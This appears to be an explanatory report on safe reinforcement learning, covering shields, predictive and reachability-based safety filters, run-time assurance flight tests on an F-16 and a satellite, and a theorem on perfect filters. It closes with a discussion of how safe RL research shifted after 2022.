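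A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces that action if it is unsafe. This works with any training algorithm, and even with policies that are already trained, but it complicates learning. Suppose the agent proposes opening the valve at 5 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The agent can learn about keeping the valve closed from the reward that follows, but the algorithm also needs a rule for what to record for the proposal to open it.

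Alshiekh and colleagues suggest two ways for the algorithm to learn from an unsafe action that the agent proposed and the shield replaced. It can assign the proposed action the reward earned by the replacement, but then, as with barrier filters, the agent isn't trained to stop proposing it. Or it can assign a penalty, which discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of them. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

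The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best route. In other experiments, shielding often sped up learning. A simulated car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

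### Masking, replacement and projection compared

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of restricting an agent to safe actions. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions, as a preemptive shield does. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it. Projection swaps an unsafe action for the closest safe one, as filters based on control barrier functions do.

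The experiment compared these ways of changing unsafe actions on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, with five training algorithms and ten runs of each. Every method used the same safe set, computed from the equations of motion and a bound on disturbances, so the experiment did not compare ways of finding unsafe actions.

No protected agent violated the safety limits. The table gives average rewards over 30 test episodes of the drone task; values closer to zero are better. Replacement here means substituting a randomly chosen safe action, and the agents received no penalty for corrections.

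| Training algorithm | Masking | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| TD3 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| DQN | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

With the fifth algorithm, SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and projection −0.20. Although simpler, replacement thus beat projection with four of the five algorithms. This ranking is tentative because scores varied widely. With discrete PPO, for example, replacement's standard deviation was 0.16, larger than most of the gaps between methods.

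Protection greatly improved some policies. Without it, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with violation rates of about 95 per cent. But discrete PPO had no violations in the test episodes even without protection, and its score of −0.11 was slightly better than that of any of its protected versions in the table.

Krasowski and colleagues think projection does badly because it leaves the machine at the edge of what is safe, where the next step offers fewer safe actions. With SAC, the filter changed 52 per cent of actions under projection and 5 per cent under replacement. Rounding errors could also leave the projection problem without a solution. The researchers would still use projection where engineers already have a barrier function. With continuous actions, masking excluded many safe actions because their version could offer only a box-shaped range centred on the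 full range of actions.

They also compared ways of learning from corrections. Adding a penalty for each unsafe action the policy proposed worked best. It raised the drone scores, averaged over the five algorithms, from −0.18 to −0.16 for replacement and from −0.24 to −0.21 for projection. This is consistent with the proof by Oh and colleagues that a perfect filter doesn't reduce reward even if the policy takes no account of it, because the proof concerns the best policy that training can eventually reach, not how quickly training reaches it.

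Recording the corrected action as the agent's own choice harmed the performance of PPO, which assumes that its data come from its own policy. With action replacement and discrete actions, the score fell from −0.13 to −0.42.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield forbids any action that has a chance of leading to a violation. On a slippery floor, where almost any step might end in a fall, this could leave the agent with almost no permitted actions. Probabilistic shields use an abstract model with probabilities and allow actions that carry some risk.

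*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that builds such shields. It calculates each action's risk, the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold, or the least risky ones if none qualify. In a grid world with slippery tiles beside lava, agents with shields set to thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. An unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

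A threshold on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole episode. An agent that takes an independent 1 per cent risk of an accident at each of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that the δ-shield, a widely used type, does not guarantee a limit on total risk. It only blocks actions that are riskier than the safest one by more than a set factor or amount. They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some safe policies.

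A shield cannot always allow every policy that keeps the risk of death within a set limit while blocking every policy that exceeds it. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the limit is a 50 per cent chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal door only in the left room stays within the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. To allow both policies, the shield would have to permit the fatal door in both rooms, but then an agent could take it in both and would always die.

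Heck and colleagues build shields that keep track of the agent's earlier choices and permit some safe policies while ruling out others. They tested these on a simulated drone delivery in which the agent could fail at most 20 per cent of the time. An agent trained only for reward failed 24 per cent of the time, and adding a δ-shield made no difference. The classical shield prevented all failures but allowed only 21 per cent of the agent's choices. One of the new shields, built from recorded behaviour, allowed 66 per cent and kept the failure rate at the 20 per cent limit.

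Another version, which needs no recordings, starts with only the safest actions and adds others between episodes when the total risk permits. Both versions may need a very large record of past choices before they become permissive.

These methods assume that the probabilities are known. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate them while the agent explores and compute the shield from the estimates. The shield is least reliable early on, when the estimates rest on few observations. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) is more cautious. It starts from an initial safe region, uses one dataset to propose a larger region, and adopts that region only if a separate dataset confirms it.

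### When the agent cannot see the whole state

If the agent has only partial information, the shield must forbid any action that would be unsafe in some state consistent with the observations so far. Suppose the small tank's gauge can't distinguish 2 litres from 3. With the valve closed and free, opening it is safe at 2 litres but not at 3, so the shield must forbid opening it.

When the environment is only partially observed, the shield has to track sets of possible states instead of single states, and there can be very many sets. The tank's 21 winning states alone form about two million. Pranger and Könighofer credit Carr and colleagues (2023) with extending shields to such environments.

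### What the guarantee depends on

If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the small tank's level can actually rise by 3 litres per step. The shield would still permit opening the valve at 2 litres, and two steps later the level could be 8.

Designers can guard against this by including more outcomes in the abstraction, but then no shield may exist. If the small tank's abstraction allows a rise of 3 litres, all 24 states are lost, because opening the valve could always cause an overflow within two steps and keeping it closed would eventually empty the tank.

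A shield also prevents only the harms that its rule describes. Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest with rules about when to surface for oxygen and divers. The agent never broke these rules and scored about as well as before, but they did not stop it from hitting other objects.

The agent learned from screen images, but the researchers took the shield's inputs directly from the game simulator. On a real machine, sensors would have to supply those inputs, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that engineers would also have to verify the perception system.

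The number of states is often the biggest obstacle, because each added variable multiplies it. The game for the 100-litre tank has 602 states. A game for two such tanks with a shared water supply could have about 360,000, and one for three tanks about 218 million. Krasowski and colleagues therefore consider shields of this type suitable only for small, discrete state spaces.

### Shields for larger problems

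The oldest remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For the simulated car, Alshiekh and colleagues reduced the shield's input to which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and the computer built the shield in two seconds. Deciding what to leave out takes expertise, which Pranger and Könighofer consider one reason RL researchers have seldom used shields. Their software writes the model automatically for grid worlds, but it lists every state individually, so it works only for small problems. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent many states at once.

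Designers can also split a problem into parts. Pranger and Könighofer cite a 2025 method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling for systems with several agents, in which each agent's shield relies on guarantees about the others. For instance, if each of the three tanks had a guaranteed share of the water, three games of 602 states each could replace one game of 218 million. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) speeds up the calculation by avoiding linear programming, an optimisation technique that scales poorly. Its method keeps strict guarantees throughout learning, but the environment must still be finite and its safety-related behaviour known.

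Other shielding methods replace part of the calculation with learning, which weakens the guarantee. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on how accurate its learned risk estimate is, and its theory mainly covers environments without randomness. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues train a network to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In simulated city navigation, this made training considerably safer than checking one step at a time, without reducing task performance.

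*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) keeps a formal guarantee for machines in continuous motion with up to ten state variables. It uses a learned backup manoeuvre instead of computing the whole safe set. Some roboticists now use "shield" more loosely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) applies the term to a filter for simulated four-legged robots that relies on a neural network's prediction of falls rather than a logical rule or finite model.

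## Predictive and reachability-based safety filters

A barrier function requires an engineer to write down a safety margin, and a shield requires an environment small enough to list every state. Two other types of safety filter predict how the machine will move. A predictive filter simulates each proposed action and accepts it only if a backup plan could then bring the machine to a known safe state. For a reachability filter, engineers compute the largest safe set of states in advance, and the filter rejects any action that would take the machine outside it.

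Suppose a robot drives at speed 4 towards a wall at position 10, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 per second. Stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/4$, which is 4 at this speed, so the robot must begin full braking by position 6. If it is still travelling at 4 at position 7, it will hit the wall whatever it does.

### Checking that a backup plan exists

Suppose a predictive filter makes a decision every half second, and the policy always proposes to keep the speed at 4. At position 3, the filter predicts that the proposed action would take the robot to position 5. Full braking from there would stop it at 9, so the filter accepts the action. At position 5, the same proposal would take the robot to position 7, which is too late to stop, so the filter rejects it. The simplest filter would then brake fully and stop the robot at 9. A less intrusive one would apply the mildest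 braking that keeps a backup plan available, a deceleration of about 0.94 for the next half second.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this search into an optimisation problem that the filter solves at every step:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \lVert u_0-u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathcal X,\quad u_i\in\mathcal U,\quad x_N\in\mathcal S_{\text{end}} .$$

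The filter plans $N$ actions ahead using a model $f$ of the machine. Every predicted state must obey the safety limits $\mathcal X$, every action must be one the motors can deliver ($\mathcal U$), and the plan must end in a small set of states $\mathcal S_{\text{end}}$ where a simple controller is known to keep the machine safe. For the robot, these could be the states in which it stands still in front of the wall. Among these plans, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal. The machine carries out only that first action, and the filter then plans again.

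When the filter finds no full-length plan, it plans over a shorter period. If the model is exact, the unused part of its last plan is always a solution for that period, so the machine can always reach the final safe set.

When the model is learned from data, its errors build up over the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the predicted path with a tube that widens at each step and contains the true path with a chosen probability. If a robot's position must stay below 10 and the prediction might be off by 0.1 after one step and 0.2 after two, the plan must keep the predicted position below 9.9 and then below 9.8. They demonstrated the method on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without overshooting, starting with a little data from near its hanging position. They presented the filter as an answer to the safe exploration problem that Amodei and colleagues had described two years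 earlier.

A small deviation from the model can still leave the filter without a valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) therefore adds a second optimisation problem that allows violations of the limits but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, which steers the machine back to states where the original filter works.

### Run-time assurance

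Aerospace engineers use the term run-time assurance for systems that supervise a controller while it runs and override it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A collision avoidance system, introduced on F-16s in late 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

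Run-time assurance is appealing for learned controllers because engineers can verify the monitor and the backup without verifying the main controller. This verification doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain a neural network. The main controller can be a person, a learned policy or, as *Human-AI Safety* proposes, an AI system in conversation with a user. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance doesn't replace confidence in the main controller.

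Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a predictive filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Its backup plan is a level 180-degree turn. The filter simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state, finds the smallest safety margin $h$ along the way, and mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)} .$$

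When the margin is large, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. As the margin runs out, $\lambda$ approaches 1 and the backup takes over. The constant $\beta$ sets how late this happens.

In September 2024, the group completed 14 tests over five flights, and the pilot sometimes deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the filter prevented both. For g-force, the system capped the pilot's command, but the measured force still exceeded the limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond. The filter's model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind, so the model evidently doesn't need much detail to be useful. But a person was flying, so these flights did not test the filter on a learned policy.

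### Computing the largest safe set

The quality of a fixed backup plan limits how permissive a predictive filter can be. If the robot's backup plan braked at 1 instead of 2, the robot would need a distance of 8 to stop. The filter would then intervene at position 2, although the robot could safely continue to position 6 by braking at 2.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids this by finding the best possible manoeuvre from every state. It starts from a margin $g(s)$ that is negative in the failure set, such as the distance to the wall, $10-x$. The safety value function is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it behaves as safely as possible from now on:

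$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ g(s_t).$$

This value function depends only on the worst moment, whereas an ordinary one in RL adds up future rewards. The largest safe set contains exactly the states where $V$ is zero or more. While the robot in the example is driving towards the wall, its best option is to brake fully, so $V=10-x-v^2/4$. At a speed of 4, the value is 1 at position 5, 0 at position 6 and −1 at position 7.

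The value function satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\,g(s),\ \max_{a}\min_{d}V(s')\Big\}.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $d$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin still to come. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the full problem as a game in which the controller maximizes the worst margin and the disturbance minimizes it. If a tailwind can cancel up to 0.4 of the robot's braking, only 1.6 is guaranteed. The robot then needs a distance of 5 to stop, so it must start braking at position 5.

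Engineers traditionally solve the equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the robot's position and speed give 10,000 states, but six variables give a trillion. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, and even the simplified model of the F-16 has eight.

### Learning the value function

For larger machines, researchers train a neural network to approximate $V$, using RL with the safety margin in place of the reward. The equation above is unsuitable for this because it has solutions other than $V$. For example, if the margin never falls below −100, a network that outputs −100 for every state, marking them all as doomed, still satisfies the equation because the smaller of $g(s)$ and −100 is always −100.

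The usual remedy, which *λ-Reachability* (2026) credits to Fisac and colleagues, is to add a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Without disturbances, the equation becomes

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\,g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

This equation has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it. The equation amounts to assuming that the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original safety value.

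For any smaller $\gamma$, though, a distant crash counts for less. Suppose a machine has a margin of 5 until an unavoidable crash $n$ steps away, and −1 from then on. The discounted value is $5-6\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.995$, this is positive if the crash is at least 37 steps away, so the state is classed as safe even though the crash is unavoidable. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of the value function in this way. It proposes a version whose safe boundary closely matched the classical solution in numerical tests.

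The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning a good estimate also takes many samples, which are hard to collect safely on a real machine. In practice, the filter usually learns in a simulator, where its mistakes do no damage. Networks can also forget what they learned earlier.

### The theorem on perfect filters

Many researchers have assumed that hard safety limits during training hold back the policy's final performance. In 2025, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac proved that this need not happen if the filter blocks only what it must. Their safety-critical problem is

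$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,s_t\notin\mathcal F\ \text{for all } t\,\big]=1 .$$

The policy may maximise average reward, but it must avoid the failure set $\mathcal F$ with certainty. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set, and call an action safe in state $s$ if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ has two properties:

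- whatever action the policy proposes, $\phi(s,a)$ is a safe action
- if the proposed action is already safe, $\phi(s,a)=a$

The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. In the filtered problem, the filter is part of the environment. The learner proposes $a$, and both the reward and the next state follow from $\phi(s,a)$. The learner needs no information about the filter.

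The theorem has three parts. First, any algorithm trained in the filtered problem stays in the safe set throughout learning. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary RL problems with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem. Third, the best policy for the filtered problem, run with the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy for the safety-critical problem.

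The system stays safe during learning because the episode starts in $\Omega^*$, every filtered action keeps the state there, and $\Omega^*$ contains no failures. Convergence guarantees still hold because the filtered problem is an ordinary RL problem with fixed rules and bounded rewards.

For the claim about reward, Oh and colleagues compare the Bellman equations of the two problems. As $a$ ranges over all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ ranges over exactly the safe ones, so

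$$\max_{a}\Big[r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(s')\Big]=\max_{a\ \text{safe}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(s')\Big].$$

On the left, $s'$ follows from the filtered action. The two equations are identical and have only one solution, so the best achievable return is the same.

For example, suppose braking earns a reward of 1, coasting earns 2, and accelerating earns 5 but is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with braking. Proposing to brake, coast or accelerate then earns 1, 2 or 1 respectively, and the learner chooses coasting, which is also the best safe action. If the filter were too cautious and also replaced coasting with braking, every proposal would earn 1, half the reward available to a safe policy.

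The comparison is with the best safe policy. Requiring safety still reduces performance, in this example by the difference between 5 and 2. The theorem shows only that a perfect filter causes no further loss once training has converged, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular deep RL algorithm will converge.

### The Safety-Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks with Safety-Gymnasium's Car robot. In the goal task, the robot had to reach a fixed goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle and had to stay within the wall. The pillars and walls stayed in the same places, which makes these tasks easier than the benchmark's usual versions with random layouts.

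They first trained a fallback policy and a safety value function, then built two filters from them. The value-based filter uses the value function's estimate of whether a state is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the robot comes almost to a stop without an accident. Because a stationary Car stays safe, the rollout check is valid even if the fallback policy is poor.

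They trained a policy with each filter using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that reuses past experience. They compared the results with CPO and with unfiltered SAC, where a violation ended the episode. They ran each method five times and counted violations over the first 100,000 training steps of the goal task and the first 150,000 of the circle task.

| Method | Violations during training | Return on the goal task | Return on the circle task |
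|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | none on either task | matched SAC | highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | matched SAC | similar to SAC |
| SAC, no filter | most on circle, second most on goal | similar to both filtered policies | below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | most on goal, second most on circle | much lower at first, similar after longer training | very low at first, similar to SAC after longer training |

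On the circle task, the rollout-based filter also made learning much faster. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because driving faster tends to take the robot into the wall, so the filter removed many useless attempts. On the goal task, the direct route was often safe, and the filter made less difference.

The results support the theorem, but the count of zero violations excludes the filter's own training. The fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the number allotted to the goal task, without a finished filter to protect it. For the value-based filter, the group also tried several safety thresholds and kept those with the best returns and fewest violations. This is acceptable in a simulator, and one filter can serve many tasks. Learning on a real machine, however, would first require a simulator or a safe fallback. The rollout-based filter also had an unusually good model,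 because it made its predictions in the same simulator that ran the task.

### When the filter is too cautious

Nobody has a perfect filter for a complicated robot, and the theorem does not cover approximate ones. An approximate filter may let unsafe actions through, which voids the safety guarantee, or block safe ones, which reduces reward.

Yun and colleagues designed their method so that learning errors can reduce reward but not safety. Engineers first certify a small safe set around a steady state, such as hovering, along with a simple controller that keeps the machine inside it. A neural network then learns a backup policy that steers the machine into this set as quickly as possible. At each step, the filter simulates the backup policy and permits only actions after which that policy can still reach the set. If the network has learned a poor backup policy, the filter permits fewer actions.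 The learned policy therefore needs no certificate, but the equations of motion must be accurate.

The filter was tested on a simulated vehicle that had to stay within 1.8 metres of its lane's centre while following a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side. All 10,000 test episodes were safe with either a hand-designed or a learned backup policy. The learned policy enlarged the safe set by about two fifths and reduced the typical sideways tracking error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. Some of that error was unavoidable because the path itself went beyond the 1.8-metre limit.

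The harder test was a simulated quadrotor flying a vertical loop that would have taken it half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. The learned backup could recover from 84 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed one. The resulting filter was less cautious and cut the typical position error from 1.34 to 0.59 metres, again with every episode safe.

For the vehicle, Yun and colleagues compared their learned safe set with the largest safe set, calculated on a grid. With a longer planning period, the learned set covered 98.18 per cent of the largest set at the one speed they examined. The quadrotor has ten state variables, too many for a grid, so it is unknown how much of the largest safe set the learned set misses there.

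These experiments also support training with the filter in place. When Yun and colleagues added the filter only after training, the quadrotor was still safe in every episode, but its tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger. When they trained with the filter and then removed it, no episode was safe.

### Starting outside the safe set, and worn brakes

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set. Designers can usually arrange this for a parked robot, but not if someone switches on the filter when the robot is at position 7 and moving at speed 4. Oh and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee avoiding failure from outside the largest safe set.

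The assumption that the dynamics never change is harder to satisfy over a machine's lifetime. Suppose the robot's brakes wear down and deliver a deceleration of only 1.6 instead of 2. If the filter still starts braking at position 6, the robot will hit the wall at a speed of about 1.8. The designer can avoid the crash by assuming 1.6 from the start, but then the robot has to start braking at position 5 even when its brakes are new.

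Filters that don't use a model still depend on their training conditions. Ju and colleagues trained a network to predict falls. Predicting further ahead helped it catch more delayed failures, but also made it harder to train and could make the filter too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

### New surroundings and a real robot

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) measured how a filtered policy behaves in unfamiliar surroundings. They trained a policy to steer a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, around obstacles detected with a laser scanner. The filter's backup plan is to stop. At each of 20 predicted moments along the stopping path, the filter checks the robot's distance from up to 120 detected points. It combines these checks into one condition, so that the correction can be calculated with a simple formula. This takes about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 31 for solving the full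 optimisation problem.

Cinun and Hu trained the policy on five maps and tested it on three new ones, each less like the training maps than the one before. They also ran it on the real robot, with the filter on, in two obstacle layouts. The table gives the percentage of successful runs. CBF-RL, by Yang and colleagues, combines a barrier filter with a safety reward. The method in the "barrier filter" row has no backup plan.

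| Method | Small change | Medium change | Large change | Real layout 1 | Real layout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Barrier filter | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| CBF-RL | 61.2 | 46.2 | 31.0 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

The backup plan clearly helped. On the real robot, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 runs in the first layout and 23 of 30 in the second. Its three-run lead over CBF-RL in the first layout could be due to chance, but its lead in the second is far too large for chance to explain.

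On the training maps, only 0.3 per cent of SAFTER's runs ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary, but on the most unfamiliar map 38.6 per cent did. The robot's physics had not changed and the filter could detect the new obstacles, so a perfect filter would have prevented collisions on any map. It is likely that the filter was never fully reliable and that, on familiar maps, the policy avoided the tight spots where the filter fails. The safety proof covers a simplified robot that moves in a plane and receives continuous corrections, whereas the real robot has legs, receives ten commands a second and relies on a separate walking controller to carry them out.

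A weak filter can therefore still get good results on familiar maps. A more demanding test would pair the filter with a policy that tries to cause accidents, much as the test pilot did with the F-16.

### Why learning behind a filter can be slow

In the theorem, it doesn't matter how the filter replaces unsafe actions, but in practice this can determine whether the policy learns well. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain the problem in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. Suppose the robot is at position 6 and the policy might propose an acceleration of 0, 1 or 2. The filter replaces all of them with −2, so the results are identical and the learner can't tell which proposal was closest to being safe or how to improve.

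Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the policy's action with a safe one and gives the safe action more weight as the danger increases. With equal weights, the same three proposals become −1, −0.5 and 0, which now lead to different outcomes that the policy can learn from. The blending also reduces random exploration near danger. However, it changes some actions that were already safe, so the filter is no longer perfect in the theorem's sense. A half-weighted correction may also be too weak to prevent an accident, so AutoSafe keeps hard overrides for some safety checks. Cao and colleagues used AutoSafe to train a policy on a physical cart-pole, a cart that must balance a pole.

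Cinun and Hu found a large effect of this kind in their own method. Their training algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would alter the filtered one. When they instead assumed that the filter passes every change through unaltered, success on the most unfamiliar map fell from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent. Two policies trained behind the same filter can therefore perform very differently. This does not contradict Oh and colleagues' theorem, because their approach uses neither the calculation nor the assumption.

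### A learned controller in orbit

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight test in which a neural network trained with RL chose where a small satellite in low Earth orbit should point. The network had to aim a sensor in a given direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

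Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor, and eight tests that included the satellite's control hardware. The processor tests revealed a mistake in the calculation of pointing commands and showed that the satellite needed more time to settle between commands.

In orbit, the network kept the sensor outside the Sun's exclusion zone. To do this, it turned more than the permitted 30 degrees away from its target direction about 1,250 seconds into the test. The team also had a statistical monitor, trained on simulations, that uses the network's internal activity to estimate whether the network will meet its requirements. When they applied the monitor to the flight data, its estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the network exceeded the 30-degree limit.

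Hobbs and colleagues include a safety filter in their framework but leave its performance to a later paper. The flight is therefore evidence that a learned controller can respect a safety limit in orbit, but not that the filter was responsible. All of the network's training took place on the ground. Hobbs and colleagues expect that training on board may become possible later, and that safety would then depend heavily on monitors and filters because engineers could do much less testing beforehand.

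## Where safe reinforcement learning has been done since 2022, and why

Researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI brought safe exploration into AI safety, but aerospace and control engineers put a safety filter on an F-16 and sent a learned controller into orbit. Calling this a retreat could mean that the research moved, so that papers once sent to machine learning conferences now go to robotics and control ones. It could also mean that AI safety researchers left the topic while others continued working on it, or that engineers now treat it as a normal part of designing a machine.

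There is good evidence that AI safety researchers, at least at the leading companies, stopped working on safe reinforcement learning. There is little evidence that the research moved into robotics and control, because control engineers and machine learning researchers were both working on it before 2022 and still are. Engineers study it much more than they use it in everyday practice.

### The missing count

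Counting safe RL papers by venue and year would directly test whether the field has moved into robotics and control. The count would need to cover the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, robotics conferences such as ICRA and IROS, and control venues such as the Conference on Decision and Control (CDC). Nobody seems to have published such a count. In their reviews, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) instead sorted the literature by type of risk, and Kushwaha and Biron sorted it by mathematical tool and the tool's role in the algorithm.

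*RoboPaper Atlas*, a searchable index of 91,457 robotics papers by venue and year, would make part of the count easy. But it leaves out CDC and the general machine learning conferences, and searching titles for "safe" would miss many papers on barrier functions.

Kushwaha and Biron report that, in the part of the field they survey, researchers have shifted since 2017 from methods that need a model of the machine to methods that don't. They found that the most active area after 2022 combined barrier functions with Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles down. The seven earlier surveys they compared all stopped in 2022 or before, so the years this report covers are the least surveyed.

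Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's survey *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) gives a rough idea of safe RL's place in AI safety. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that ended on 1 November 2023. When they mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, safe RL formed one of four clusters, alongside human and social concerns, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. They also sorted the papers by the risk each addresses, and unsafe exploration came fifth of eight, ahead of adversarial attacks. They chose two heavily cited papers to represent unsafe exploration, including Ray and colleagues' paper on Safety Gym.

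Safe RL looks like a thriving part of AI safety in this review partly because of how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers. They looked for papers that combined a term such as "reinforcement learning" with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so a control engineer's paper could count as AI safety whether or not its author would have called it that. They were arguing for a definition of AI safety this broad. Their review also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the AI safety community publishes, and it ended before most of the growth in research on language models.

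### What AI companies and their researchers work on

Safety research is very different at the companies that build the largest models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing. Ten were about robustness and nine were about safety evaluations.

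None of the 11 categories was for safe exploration, although Amodei and colleagues' 2016 agenda was one of the main sources for them. Each paper went into the single category that fitted best, so one on safe exploration could have been counted under robustness or "safety by design", which had two papers. The number of safe exploration papers must be small, though it may not be zero.

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, who wrote the Safety Gym paper, followed the same path. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Ray co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Achiam stayed at OpenAI and became its head of mission alignment in 2024.

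Some AI safety researchers still consider safe reinforcement learning part of their field. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, includes "safe reinforcement learning & control" among 27 technical topics, with constrained MDPs and safe exploration as examples. The taxonomy doesn't show how many researchers work on the topic.

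AI safety research has also grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025 at a set of conferences that includes four on machine learning. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. Safe RL could therefore have become a much smaller part of AI safety even if its researchers published more every year.

### Both fields were there before 2022

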